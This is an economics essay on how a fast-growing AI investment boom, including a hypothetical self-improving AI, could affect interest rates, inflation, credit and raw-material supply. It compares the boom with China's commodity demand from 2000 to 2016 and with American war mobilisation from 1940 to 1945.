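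Credit conditions in September are also evidence against severe crowding out. Several Fed officials noted that loans were still broadly available, and companies were paying only a little more than the government to borrow. If AI firms had been using up most of the available savings, other firms would have found loans scarce or expensive. Only a few officials mentioned the effect of mortgage rates on housing.

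Whatever made room for AI spending, little of that room is left. Americans invest very roughly $1.2 trillion a year in housing. If AI firms doubled their spending from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, housing investment would have to fall by more than 80% to offset the increase. A self-improving AI that doubled its hardware purchases every year or so would quickly need more than a fall in housing investment could free up, and the rest would have to come from other investment, consumption, government spending or foreign lenders. The Minneapolis Fed also warns that interest rates could come under more pressure if housebuilding recovered while AI investment kept growing.

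### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Faster growth can raise interest rates before any of it arrives. Economists summarise the reason in an equation that they attribute to Frank Ramsey, a mathematician who worked on saving in the 1920s:

r = ρ + θg

The real interest rate, r, is what a lender earns after inflation. ρ (rho) measures impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if they expect to be no richer. g is the growth rate of consumption per person. θ (theta) measures how much less people value an extra dollar as they get richer. At θ = 1, a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar 1% less.

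Suppose a person expects to consume 2% more next year. A dollar will then be worth about 2% less to that person than it is today (θ = 1), and another 1% less because of impatience (ρ = 1%), so lending it makes sense only at a real interest rate of at least 3%. If everyone reasons this way, a lower rate would make them all try to borrow against their future income, and the shortage of lenders would push the rate back up to 3%. By the same reasoning, growth of 30%, which some economists think full automation could produce, gives a real rate of 31%.

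A real interest rate of 31% would be no hardship for someone whose income was also growing by 30% a year, but it would be ruinous for a family left out of the growth, with a constant income. A family that can repay $20,000 a year for 30 years can borrow about $390,000 at a real rate of 3%, but only about $65,000 at 31%. House prices would fall too, since other buyers would face the same rate, but builders would have to recover the cost of a new house much faster, so few houses would be worth building.

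The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in reverse to infer what investors believe about AI. *AGI and the EMH*, their January 2023 essay that later became a research paper, argues that the prospect of extremely powerful AI should raise long-term real rates whether it goes well or badly. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone. In data from several countries, the economists found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time, so they concluded that markets did not expect such AI in the next few decades.

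Interest rates have risen since then, and the yield on ten-year American government bonds reached 5.34% on 1 October 2026, the highest in 24 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Jefferson Says Higher Yields Signal Investors Are Reassessing Outlook* (2026). If investors expect inflation of 2%, the real yield is about 3.3%, and with the same ρ and θ the equation gives expected growth of 2.3% a year, far below 30%.

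But the average doesn't show that even investors who take explosive growth seriously may think it unlikely. Suppose they are sure that consumption will grow by either 2% or 30% a year for the next ten years. In the second case, they will be so rich that a bond's repayment is worth very little to them. The bond's price today therefore depends almost entirely on the first case, and its real yield rises as that case becomes less likely.

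| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | A little over 9% |
| 100% | 31% |

On these assumptions, a real yield of 3.3% corresponds to a 3% to 4% chance of explosive growth. The implied chance would be higher if investors expected the growth to start only after several years, or expected most of it to go to other people. It would be lower if something else, such as government borrowing or fear of inflation, had pushed yields up. The equation isn't precise enough to settle this, since real rates were close to zero for much of the 2010s even though consumption kept growing.

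Jefferson has similar doubts about the neutral rate, the real rate at which the economy runs at full capacity with stable inflation. Permanently faster productivity growth would probably raise it, because firms would want to invest more and households would save less. But the historical relationship is noisy, and AI could also make incomes more unequal, which would increase saving and push the neutral rate down, because rich households save a larger share of what they earn. According to investingLive, Cook thought in February that AI investment had possibly already raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level.

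The Minneapolis Fed's Cristina Arellano gives another reason to expect a modest effect so far. The technology sector produces about 15% of American output but accounts for only 7% of consumption, and in the standard theory the neutral rate follows growth in consumption. A self-improvement loop that mostly produced better AI research, with little new for households to buy, would raise the neutral rate less than one would expect from its effect on GDP, though its hardware purchases would still compete for savings.

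If the neutral rate rises from, say, 1% to 2%, the Fed has to set its own rate a point higher to restrain the economy as much as before. If it missed the change, it would keep rates too low and let inflation rise. It would make mortgages needlessly more expensive if it raised rates because it wrongly believed the neutral rate had risen.

### Whether productivity will bring prices down

AI could eventually lower inflation by letting firms make more with the same workers. If pay rises 3.5% a year and output per worker rises 1.5%, the labour cost of each product rises about 2%. If output per worker rises 2.5% and pay rises no faster, that cost rises only about 1%. *AI Investment Mania Has Begun to Percolate through the Economy* (Richter, 2026) reports that some Fed officials made this argument at the June meeting but expected the effect to take time.

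American productivity has been growing by about 2.5% a year, but over the past two years that has not been enough to bring inflation down. Inflation might have been higher without the productivity gains, but firms may also have kept them as profit.

According to Jefferson, firms and shareholders spend now because they expect AI to be profitable, but the goods and services it will help produce arrive later. Until then, AI adds more to demand than to supply, and prices rise. Jefferson did not say when supply would catch up in the November speech described in CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. AI can therefore raise inflation for years even if the optimistic forecasts about it are right.

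Rapid self-improvement would probably make software and drugs cheaper long before it increased the supply of houses and power lines, which compete with data centres for workers and materials. Average inflation could then be low while rent and electricity kept getting more expensive, and a central bank that looked only at the average would miss those increases.

### If the investment suddenly stops

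Interest rates and input prices would fall if AI firms stopped building, but many people would lose their jobs. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI investment accounted for about 65% of American economic growth over three quarters. Slok adds that the true share is probably somewhat smaller, because firms import much of the equipment. The economy could also still have grown more than a third as fast without AI, because interest rates would have been lower and some of the builders would have built houses instead.

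Growth depends on the change in investment, not its level. If AI firms spent $1 trillion in each of two years, their spending would add nothing to growth in the second year. If they then halved it, demand would drop by about 1.5% of GDP, though part of that loss would fall on foreign chipmakers. American output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so a halving would be serious but would cause a slump of that size only if combined with other losses.

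Debt could cause those losses. At first the largest technology companies paid for data centres mostly out of profits. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that seven of them now have more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, and almost another $1 trillion in leases that have yet to start. None of this counts as debt on their balance sheets, which show less than $1 trillion of debt. The commitments include long-term power contracts and promises to make up the difference if used chips sell for less than expected. A company that has leased a data centre for 15 years must keep paying for it, even if it cancels the ones it hasn't begun building.

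Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. In what the Fed calls circular financing, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a young AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a large customer at once.

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to borrowers including technology firms, utilities and private lenders. Losses on data centres could therefore reach companies that have nothing to do with AI. Hedge funds that had borrowed heavily might have to sell other assets to cover their losses, which would lower the prices of those assets too.

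Fed officials became worried about this only recently. Their minutes, as reported in Exame's *Fed endurece tom sobre impacto da IA na estabilidade financeira dos EUA* (2026), show that in January 2026 a few officials thought AI firms' borrowing in private markets deserved watching. By October almost all of them discussed what would happen if AI investments disappointed. The staff's assessment was milder. According to The Business Times' *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show*, they thought the system's weaknesses could amplify a shock somewhat more than usual, but that banks and households were strong enough to absorb a good deal. Political Wire's *AI Investment Wobbles Inform Monetary Policy Decisions* (2026) notes that stock and corporate-debt markets wobbled in late November over the outlook for AI investment, just as the Fed was preparing to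 raise rates again.

At the peak of Britain's railway boom in 1847, railway building took about 7% of national income, more than twice the share of American GDP that spending by the big AI investors is approaching. Railway shareholders had paid only a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments whenever the company asked, somewhat as technology firms now owe years of rent. The instalments came due while Britain was also paying for grain imports after bad harvests. Gold drained out of the Bank of England, and its interest rate reached 8% in the panic of October 1847. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their 1845 value.

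The railway investors lost money, but Britain kept about 6,000 miles of railway, much of which carried trains for the next hundred years. If AI investment collapsed, other firms could use the power lines and buildings, but the chips, which account for much of the cost, would probably be out of date within about five years.

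## China's demand for raw materials, 2000 to 2016

China's economy grew by 10.3% a year between 2002 and 2012, fast enough to double in about seven years. China bought much of the metal and oil for that growth on world markets, and its orders grew faster than mines and oil fields could expand.

China's demand put the most pressure on metals. According to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2015), China used 13% of the world's aluminium, copper, lead, nickel, tin and zinc in 2000 and 47% in 2014. Its use of these metals more than quadrupled in the ten years to 2012, growing about 16% a year. Use outside China and India rose by only 3% in total over the same decade. *The Role of Major Emerging Markets in Global Commodity Demand* (Baffes, Kabundi and colleagues, 2018) reports that, after inflation, prices rose 107% for metals, 154% for energy and 62% for food between 2000 and 2008.

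The table covers copper, iron ore and oil, with prices not adjusted for inflation. Copper prices are yearly averages from FRED's *Global price of Copper*. Iron ore prices come from FRED's *Global price of Iron Ore* and *Iron ore price drops back below $40* (2016). Oil prices come from Hamilton's *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08* (2009) and ForexLive's *From the World Bank's quarterly Commodity Markets Outlook, published today* (2016). The later shares for iron ore and copper come from CaixaBank Research.

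| | China's share of world use, 2000 | Share near the end of the boom | Price before the boom | Peak | Later trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore (tonne) | About 15% | 59% | $13 (2001) | $190 (February 2011) | $37 (December 2015) |
| Copper (tonne) | About 13% | 44% | $1,560 (2002) | $8,823 (2011) | $4,868 (2016) |
| Oil (barrel) | 6% | 12% | $20 (end of 2001) | $145 (July 2008) | Under $30 (January 2016) |

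The first two shares for 2000 are stand-ins. The first is China's share of world steel output, and the second is its share of the six metals together. The iron ore prices aren't strictly comparable either, because the earlier price was agreed once a year between miners and steelmakers, while the later benchmark includes shipping to China. Even so, the rise from $13 to $190 is far more than the change of benchmark could explain.

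### Why mines could not keep up

Mining companies entered the boom after years of low prices. Iron ore had stayed between $11 and $15 a tonne since 1992, which gave them little reason to open new mines. In October 2001, with copper at 63 cents a pound, the American producer Phelps Dodge cut output and 1,400 jobs, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

A large new mine typically takes five to ten years to explore, license and build. SMM's *How Long Will the Global Iron Ore Surplus Last?* cites World Bank economist John Baffes as saying that metal shortages and gluts usually clear in one to two years. That may be long enough to expand a working mine or close a costly one, but the shortage created by China's demand was too large for expansions alone, and copper's price took nine years to rise from its low to its peak.

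Roberts, Saunders and colleagues, in *China's Evolving Demand for Commodities*, find that exporters largely failed to anticipate China's demand, so new supply only began to lower prices noticeably in 2011. Kilian and Hicks, in *Did Unexpectedly Strong Economic Growth Cause the Oil Price Shock of 2003-2008?*, tracked revisions to professional forecasts of economic growth and found that forecasters, too, had repeatedly underestimated it, above all in emerging Asia.

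China's economy had grown quickly since the 1980s, but it had little effect on metal prices until its share of the market rose. When a country uses 13% of the world's metal, growth of 16% a year in its purchases adds about 2% a year to world demand. At a share of 40%, the same growth adds more than 6%. China's growth also used an unusually large amount of metal. Its cities gained about 21 million people a year, and construction took more than half of its steel. Its own iron ore is low-grade and lies far from many of its steel mills, so imports rose from about a quarter of its ore supply in the early 1990s to at least half.

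### Why prices fell after 2011

High prices eventually led mining companies to invest far more. MoneyWeek's *Don't believe the 'supercycle' hype* reports that their capital spending rose from $30 billion to $160 billion a year, though an investment magazine's figures are only a rough guide. Many of the new mines opened just as China's growth was slowing. Chinese developers had built more homes than they could sell, and the country's steel consumption fell by 5.4% in 2015.

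New supply probably did more than weaker demand to bring prices down. CFA Institute's *The Commodities Crash* (2016) points out that prices had been falling since 2011, although China's demand for iron ore and coal did not fall until 2015. China imported a record 953 million tonnes of iron ore that year, even as the price fell toward its low.

A rough calculation suggests that China's slowdown explains only part of the fall in metals prices, as Abiad and Wei (2016) also argue. They report that prices fell by half. *CHARTS* (2016), an article on a mining news site, cites estimates that one percentage point less growth in China lowers metals prices by 1.3% to 5.5%. China's growth slowed by about 3.5 points, which would lower prices by less than a fifth even at the top of that range.

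Mines keep producing in a glut because their owners have already paid to build them. A mine that cost $5 billion is worth running as long as the ore sells for more than it costs to dig and ship, even if the owner never recovers the $5 billion. In iron ore, new low-cost mines in Australia and Brazil stayed open and drove older, costlier mines, many of them in China, out of business. Makers of memory chips fear the same outcome if they build too many factories.

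Gluts can also last longer than shortages. *Commodity Price Supercycles* (2016), a Bank of Canada article, identifies three long cycles in commodity prices since 1899, before the one that peaked in 2011. In those three, prices rose for 5 to 17 years and then fell for 14 to 28. The 2011 peak was 33.5% above the long-term trend, compared with 10% to 20% for the earlier peaks.

### What drove oil to $145

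The price of oil rose sevenfold between the end of 2001 and July 2008, although China still used less than a tenth of the world's oil in 2007. Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, attributes the last and steepest part of the rise to strong demand and flat production. Output stayed near 85 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2007, as old fields declined and Saudi Arabia pumped less. China's consumption rose by 870,000 barrels a day in those two years, so other countries had to use less. The United States, Europe and Japan together cut their use by almost 800,000 barrels a day.

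Hamilton then estimates how far the price had to rise to force such cuts. The world economy grew by about 10% over 2004 and 2005, which raised oil use by 5 million barrels a day. It grew as fast in the next two years, so by early 2008 buyers would have wanted about 90.5 million barrels a day at the 2005 price of $55, but producers supplied only 85.5 million. If supply is fixed, the price must rise by a factor of (90.5/85.5)^(1/d), where d is the demand elasticity. The resulting price is $142, close to the actual peak, if d is 0.06, but only $97 if d is 0.10.

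Published estimates of the elasticity are consistent with either figure, so Hamilton looks at oil inventories. If the price had been higher than it needed to be, unsold oil would have piled up, but American refiners held less crude than usual in late 2007 and early 2008. The fall in economic activity was too small to explain the price's collapse to $40 by December 2008, so Hamilton has to assume that drivers and firms had by then become more responsive to price.

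Lutz Kilian, an economist then at the University of Michigan, tried to separate the causes statistically. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (Kilian, 2009) distinguishes disruptions to oil supply, changes in world demand for all industrial commodities, and changes in demand for oil alone, such as when buyers fear a shortage. Kilian measures world demand by the cost of shipping dry cargo such as ore, coal and grain, which rises when industry worldwide is busy. By this method, world demand was the main cause of the surge, which began in 2003, well before Hamilton's shock.

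Others blamed speculators. The fund manager Michael Masters told the US Senate that investment funds held a quarter of a trillion dollars in commodity futures, which are contracts to buy at a set price on a later date. Masters argued that these purchases had raised futures prices, which in turn raised the price of physical oil. Kilian and Murphy tested the idea in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market* (2010) by adding the amount of stored oil to Kilian's model, using monthly data from 1973 to 2009. Traders who buy oil because they expect higher prices have to store it, so the amount in storage and the price should rise together. That happened in 1979 and 1990 but not between 2003 and 2008. The model attributes nearly all of the 2003 to 2008 price surge to world economic growth.

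Speculation could raise oil prices without any build-up of stocks if buyers bought the same amount at any price, but Kilian and Murphy estimate a demand elasticity of 0.26, well above zero. At that elasticity, Hamilton's shortfall would have raised the price to only about $68, so Kilian and Murphy need a much larger rise in demand than Hamilton to explain the price. Producers may also have speculated by leaving oil in the ground. In April 2008 the Saudi king said he had ordered some new finds to be left for future generations. Hamilton accepts that investors' money helped push the price too high in July 2008, but still considers low elasticity and flat production the main causes.

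### Whether oil helped cause the recession

American households spent a little over 4% of their budgets on energy in 2002 and almost twice that in 2008. That increase is about eight times the most that higher memory chip prices cost households in 2026. The increase also led people to put off buying cars, especially large ones. Between May and July 2008, sales of American-built light trucks, including SUVs, were more than 25% lower than a year earlier, while sales of imported cars rose by 10%, whereas a general fall in incomes would have reduced sales of both.

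Hamilton uses several models to estimate how fast the American economy would have grown without the oil shock. Output actually grew at an annual rate of 0.7% over the four quarters from late 2007, officially a period of recession. With no fall in car production, growth would have been 1.2%. A model by the economists Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí gives 1.4% without the oil shock, and an older equation of Hamilton's gives 4.2%, which would make oil responsible for the entire downturn. Hamilton finds the last result hard to believe, but concludes that without the shock the economy would have grown slowly and avoided recession until the financial crisis of late 2008.

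At the conference where Hamilton presented the paper, David Romer objected that the equation behind the largest estimate did not account for the fall since the 1970s in the energy used per dollar of output. Robert Gordon complained that the paper left out the housing bubble. Hamilton replied that falling construction had reduced growth about as much in the year before the recession, when the economy still grew, as it did during the recession.

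Kilian's 2009 paper suggests that an oil price rise caused by world growth does less harm at first, because the same growth increases demand for American exports. The damage comes in the second year, when the boost to exports fades but oil is still expensive. In a comment published with Hamilton's paper, Kilian agreed that oil and other commodities had played an important part in the recession. Central banks found it hard to judge the combined effect of world growth and expensive oil. The European Central Bank raised interest rates on 3 July 2008, the day oil peaked, and judged the euro area's economy sound.

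### The food crisis of 2007 and 2008

Demand from China and India was a less likely cause of high food prices. Their shares of world grain consumption stayed at about 22% and 10%, because people eat little more grain as they get richer. The World Bank estimates that a 10% rise in incomes in developing countries lowers real farm prices by about 5%. Vegetable oil was an exception, since China's share of world consumption rose to a fifth.

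Biofuels are a stronger candidate for the cause of rising food prices. American and European governments required or subsidised fuel made from maize and vegetable oil, which took crops and land away from food. Donald Mitchell, a World Bank economist, estimated in 2008 that biofuels and their side effects, including low grain stocks and export bans, accounted for 70% to 75% of the rise in food prices since 2002. He attributed the rest to higher energy and fertiliser prices and a weaker dollar. In 2010 Baffes and Tassos Haniotis, also writing for the World Bank, judged that biofuels had a smaller effect than people had first thought.

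Export bans were especially important for rice, which is rarely made into fuel. When India, Vietnam and others restricted exports to protect their own consumers, importers rushed to buy what was left, and the price more than doubled in the first four months of 2008. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson attribute about 45% of the rise in rice prices from 2006 to 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices, to governments shielding their home markets. Their figures can't be added to Mitchell's because his already include export bans.

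China still contributed indirectly to higher food prices, because its demand for oil made fertiliser, transport and farm fuel more expensive and biofuels more profitable. A large buyer can therefore raise food prices even if it buys no food.

Maros Ivanic and Will Martin estimated in 2008 that higher food prices had pushed about 105 million people in poor countries into poverty. They used household surveys from nine countries to work out who bought more food than they sold, and scaled up the result. Derek Headey, an economist at the International Food Policy Research Institute, later found that fewer people around the world reported trouble affording food in 2008 than in 2005, because incomes had grown quickly in countries such as India. Both findings can be right, since Ivanic and Martin counted only the effect of prices. Even when the world as a whole is getting richer, a family that spends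 half its budget on food can buy about 9% less overall if food prices rise 20% and its income doesn't change.

### Who gained and who lost

The largest gains went to people in China, where output per person more than doubled in a decade. Exporters such as Australia, Brazil, Chile and Canada gained too. Roberts and colleagues credit Chinese demand with supporting those economies through the global financial crisis. A Chinese government building programme boosted that demand in 2009. More than half of the world's poor live in developing countries that export commodities, according to Baffes and colleagues, so the boom did not simply move money from poor countries to rich ones. But governments that had come to rely on mining income lost much of it after 2011.

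Importers paid more for oil and metal but less for manufactured goods, because China made much of the metal into cheap products for export. The economists Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimate that each percentage-point increase in Chinese imports' share of the American market lowered consumer prices by 1.9%, with larger falls for the goods that poorer households buy. The losses fell on workers who had made competing products. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. A self-improving AI that used its metal mainly to do more research would not compensate other buyers in this way until the research produced something they wanted.

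Oil clearly meets the definition of single-market disruption. The metals do too, since countries other than China and India barely increased their use of metals in a decade when their economies grew by a quarter. Severe disruption is harder to attribute to China. Poor families that bought most of their food suffered it in 2008, but mostly for reasons other than China's demand, and the American recession became deep only when the banks failed.

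### A doubling in seven years and a doubling in one

China's demand for raw materials grew faster than mines could increase supply, even though its economy took seven years to double. If demand doubled every year, the gap between supply and demand would be far larger by the time new capacity opened.

| Time until a new mine opens | Demand after 10% growth a year | Demand after doubling every year |
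|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 1,024 times |

If a buyer started with 13% of the world's metal, as China did, and doubled its purchases every year, it would want more than the entire original supply after three years. At China's actual growth rate of 16% a year, this takes about 14 years. When demand grows 10% a year and a mine takes five years to open, demand outgrows supply in the meantime. To keep that gap from being any larger when demand doubles every year, companies would have to open new mines in about eight months. Much faster growth would also use up the richest ores sooner.

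Faster growth also makes it more expensive to misjudge when the growth will end. If demand stops growing a year earlier than mining companies expected, growth of 10% a year leaves them with about 10% too much capacity, while annual doubling leaves them with twice what they need. Mining executives who remember the years after 2011 might refuse to build for a customer growing that fast unless it paid in advance.

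## American war mobilisation, 1940 to 1945

During the Second World War, American manufacturers were able to supply rapidly growing military demand largely because the federal government paid for the factories. Federal military spending rose from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $86.8 billion in 1943, doubling about every seven months. That is faster than the growth Epoch AI projects for AI chips. Over the same three years, the military's share of national output rose from 3% to 43%.

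### How much output grew

The spending figures below come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* (2025). The shares up to 1944 use the totals in the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), and the 1945 share comes from VoxEU. Real GDP comes from the bureau's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), and the output of each industry comes from the historian Tassava. The last five columns set 1939 at 100.

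| Year | Military spending | Share of GDP | Real GDP | Aircraft | Aluminium | Steel | Rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $2.8 billion | 3% | 109 | 245 | 126 | 131 | 109 |
| 1941 | $15.4 billion | 12% | 128 | 630 | 189 | 171 | 144 |
| 1942 | $53.5 billion | 32% | 152 | 1,706 | 318 | 190 | 152 |
| 1943 | $86.8 billion | 43% | 178 | 2,842 | 561 | 202 | 202 |
| 1944 | $97.3 billion | 43% | 192 | 2,805 | 474 | 197 | 206 |
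| 1945 | $84.8 billion | 37% | 191 | – | – | – | – |

Nearly all of this came after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then, manufacturers had completed only one in twelve of the roughly 300,000 aircraft they would build by the end of the war, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Steel was an exception because mills had stood partly idle since the Depression. Its output rose 71% between 1939 and 1941, but only another 18% by 1943. Aluminium production depended more on new plants, and it tripled between 1941 and 1943.

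Higgs (1992) reports in *Wartime Prosperity* that the government paid for two-thirds of all investment in factories and their equipment between mid-1940 and mid-1945. Tax concessions and other subsidies encouraged most of the rest. Manufacturers therefore risked little of their own money on plants that might be useless when the war ended. Memory-chip makers and mining companies hold back from building new plants because they bear that risk themselves.

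Official figures show real GDP rising 77% between 1940 and 1944, which is probably too high. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, put the growth in output at 25% after leaving out soldiers' pay and food and marking down overpriced munitions. But both sets of figures suggest that less was left for non-military uses at the height of the build-up. By the official figures, output other than military spending was about 10% lower in 1943 than in 1941. Higgs, using Kuznets's data, puts the fall at 14%.

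### Priority orders and the Controlled Materials Plan

The armed forces mostly got materials through priority orders rather than by outbidding other customers. A supplier had to fill a priority order before any order with a lower rating, whatever price the other customer offered.

Priority ratings work as long as the top-rated orders need only a small part of the supply. But every procurement officer wanted the top rating, and by mid-1942 so many orders had it that officials created a higher one. That summer, TIME's *Production Tripped Up* reported that the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge, had issued priorities for 85 million tons of steel within a year and had little idea where much of it had gone. The country's mills could make at most 90 million tons a year.

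Ratings also didn't ensure that a project got all the materials it needed. Suppose there is enough steel, copper and aluminium for two-thirds of the top-rated projects, and each material goes to a random two-thirds of them. Only about 30% of the projects get all three, and most of the rest have materials they can't use. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines stopped briefly because they had run out of materials. One planning official wanted to tear down half-finished buildings to recover the materials in them.

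Donald Nelson, the board's head, persuaded the military late that year to scale back its demands for 1943. The board then introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each buyer a fixed quantity instead of a place in the queue. The plan covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium (War Production Board, *Controlled Materials Plan*, 1942). Manufacturers listed how much of each material went into each product, and fourteen agencies, including the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supply, used those lists to work out what they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment to divide among its contractors. In the example above, the board would approve two-thirds of the projects and supply each of them with all three materials.

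The plan came too late to explain most of the expansion. It was not in full operation until 1 July 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943), and Field dates the peak of economic mobilisation to November 1943. Higgs cites wartime officials who later gave more credit to the country's enormous wealth than to their own planning.

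The government also banned some products. Carmakers had resisted switching to weapons because a company that stopped making cars would lose customers to rivals that carried on. A ban on making civilian cars from early 1942 removed that worry, since it applied to every company. Even so, the car companies did not contribute substantially to aircraft production until 1943.

### Substitutes for copper and rubber

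Copper was so scarce that the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb, borrowed silver to use instead. The project's Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the bomb using large electromagnets, whose coils needed huge amounts of conducting metal. Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* recounts that the US Treasury lent the plant 14,700 tons of silver, valued at $600 million. Copper sold for about 12 cents a pound, so the silver was worth roughly 170 times as much as the same weight of copper.

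The loan made sense because the silver sat unused in government vaults and the magnets did not consume it. All but 67 tons went back after the war. Few materials have a substitute that someone already holds unused in such large quantities.

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber, which the United States had effectively no way to produce at home, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. The government paid for a new synthetic rubber industry, whose output rose from roughly 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. In the meantime it rationed tyres. It also rationed petrol, partly to make tyres last longer by reducing driving.

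### Price ceilings, ration books and taxes

A worker who builds bombers earns wages but makes nothing households can buy. The economist John Maynard Keynes saw this as the central problem of paying for a war, because prices rise unless something stops people from spending the extra money (Phenomenal World, 2022).

American consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 10.3% in the six months before April 1942. The government had already set price ceilings on individual goods, and in February 1942 its weekly war bulletin, *Victory* (1942), reported tighter ceilings on steel, wool, new tyres and many other goods. The General Maximum Price Regulation then froze most prices at their March 1942 level, and a labour board limited wage increases to about 15%.

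A price ceiling keeps a good cheap without making it less scarce. If the army takes a quarter of a fixed supply of meat and the demand elasticity is 0.5, the price would have to rise 78% before civilians wanted a quarter less. At the old price they still want all of it, so the shops run out. The Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* points out that the ceilings therefore required rationing of meat, dairy products, sugar, petrol and clothes. Cato, a libertarian think tank, regards this as a serious drawback of the policy. But under rationing a poor family could still afford its share of the meat, which it might not have been able to do at a price 78% higher.

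Taxes and war bonds absorbed some of people's extra income. The number of Americans who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and employers began to deduct income tax from wages. Taxes covered $137 billion of the war's $304 billion cost, by Tassava's account, and the government borrowed the rest. About 85 million Americans bought war bonds, which postponed much of their spending until after the war. The Federal Reserve held interest rates on government bonds very low throughout the war, so higher rates did not restrain demand, whereas in 2026 they are supposed to.

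### What civilians gave up

In the standard account, Americans fought the war without consuming less. By official figures, total consumption rose about 5% between 1941 and 1944 after inflation, roughly in line with the population. Manufacturing workers earned about a quarter more in real terms in 1945 than in 1940, and department-store sales in November 1944 were higher than in any earlier month.

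Higgs argues that official price figures hide a fall in living standards. The figures recorded mostly legal prices, but many people paid more on the black market or got worse goods for the same money. A shirt that costs the same as before but wears out twice as fast has in effect doubled in price. Higgs therefore recalculated consumption using a price index that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had built to allow for hidden inflation.

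| Consumption after inflation (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official total | 110.5 | 112.4 | 115.9 | 123.4 | 136.3 |
| Higgs's estimate per person | 108.7 | 101.9 | 102.0 | 106.8 | 126.1 |

By this measure, consumption per person fell 6% in two years and did not regain its 1941 level until after the war. Higgs thinks the estimate is too optimistic because the price index covers the whole economy, not just consumer goods, and munitions prices rose much less than civilian ones.

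The estimate also has a weakness in the other direction, because it divides consumption by the whole population, including soldiers, who got most of what they used from the military. The historian Harold Vatter pointed out to Higgs that the number of civilians fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944. By rough population figures, consumption per civilian was about the same in both years, even with Higgs's prices. Higgs calls this unsettling because it treats sending millions of people to war as making the remaining civilians better off.

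Higgs makes a stronger case about hardships that price indexes don't record. Nobody could buy a new car at any price, which was worse than if the price had doubled. The average working week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, and the rate of disabling injuries per hour had risen more than 30% by 1943. Millions of people moved to crowded towns near war factories, where rent controls gave landlords little reason to make repairs.

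Much of the output diverted to the war came from private investment, which fell 64% between 1941 and 1943. Officials had expected this. The College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three* describes a January 1942 estimate that the planned military budget would require cuts of 80% in business investment and 70% in consumer durables such as cars, but only 4% in basic consumer goods.

Whether the war caused severe disruption depends on whose consumption is counted. Consumption per person fell far enough, and for long enough, to meet the definition if Higgs's prices are right, but consumption per civilian hardly fell. Many of the poorest Americans gained, because they found better jobs and rationing guaranteed them a share of scarce goods. The fall was small for a country that had given two-fifths of its output to the military, and Higgs agrees that civilians were probably better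 off on average than in the 1930s.

### Prices after the controls ended

The annual rate of inflation averaged 3.5% while price controls were strictest, from April 1942 to June 1946, then jumped to 28% over the next six months. Households had years of savings to spend, and many wanted cars and refrigerators, which had not been on sale since 1942.

The official price index rose about 13% in those six months, but some of that increase had happened earlier without being recorded. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff estimated that the index understated consumer prices by 4.8% to 7.3% in June 1946. If it caught up by the end of the year, roughly half of the rise was wartime inflation recorded late. Price controls had postponed the other half, and the delay was useful because factories were making consumer goods again by 1946, so people could buy them with their savings. Higgs estimated that consumption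 per person rose 18% in a year.

### Whether the war made factories more efficient

Wartime factories produced far more, but they may have made worse use of their workers and machines. Economists measure this with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that it fell 1.4% a year in manufacturing from 1941 to 1948, after rising about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. From 1941 to 1945 it fell 5.1% a year, or nearly a fifth in total.

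Field blames shortages, hoarding and, above all, sudden changes in what factories had to make. A factory that has learned to build the B-24 bomber cheaply must start learning again when it switches to the B-29, which cost about three times as much on average. The cost of each model falls as workers gain experience, yet the factory may be no more efficient at the end than at the start. Most of what workers had learned also lost its value when the country stopped making bombers.

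Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that productivity rose on individual aircraft production lines when orders increased. The study used changes in military strategy, which changed the types of aircraft the government wanted for reasons unrelated to how well any plant was run. Most of the gains came in plants that were short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, gave more work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism.

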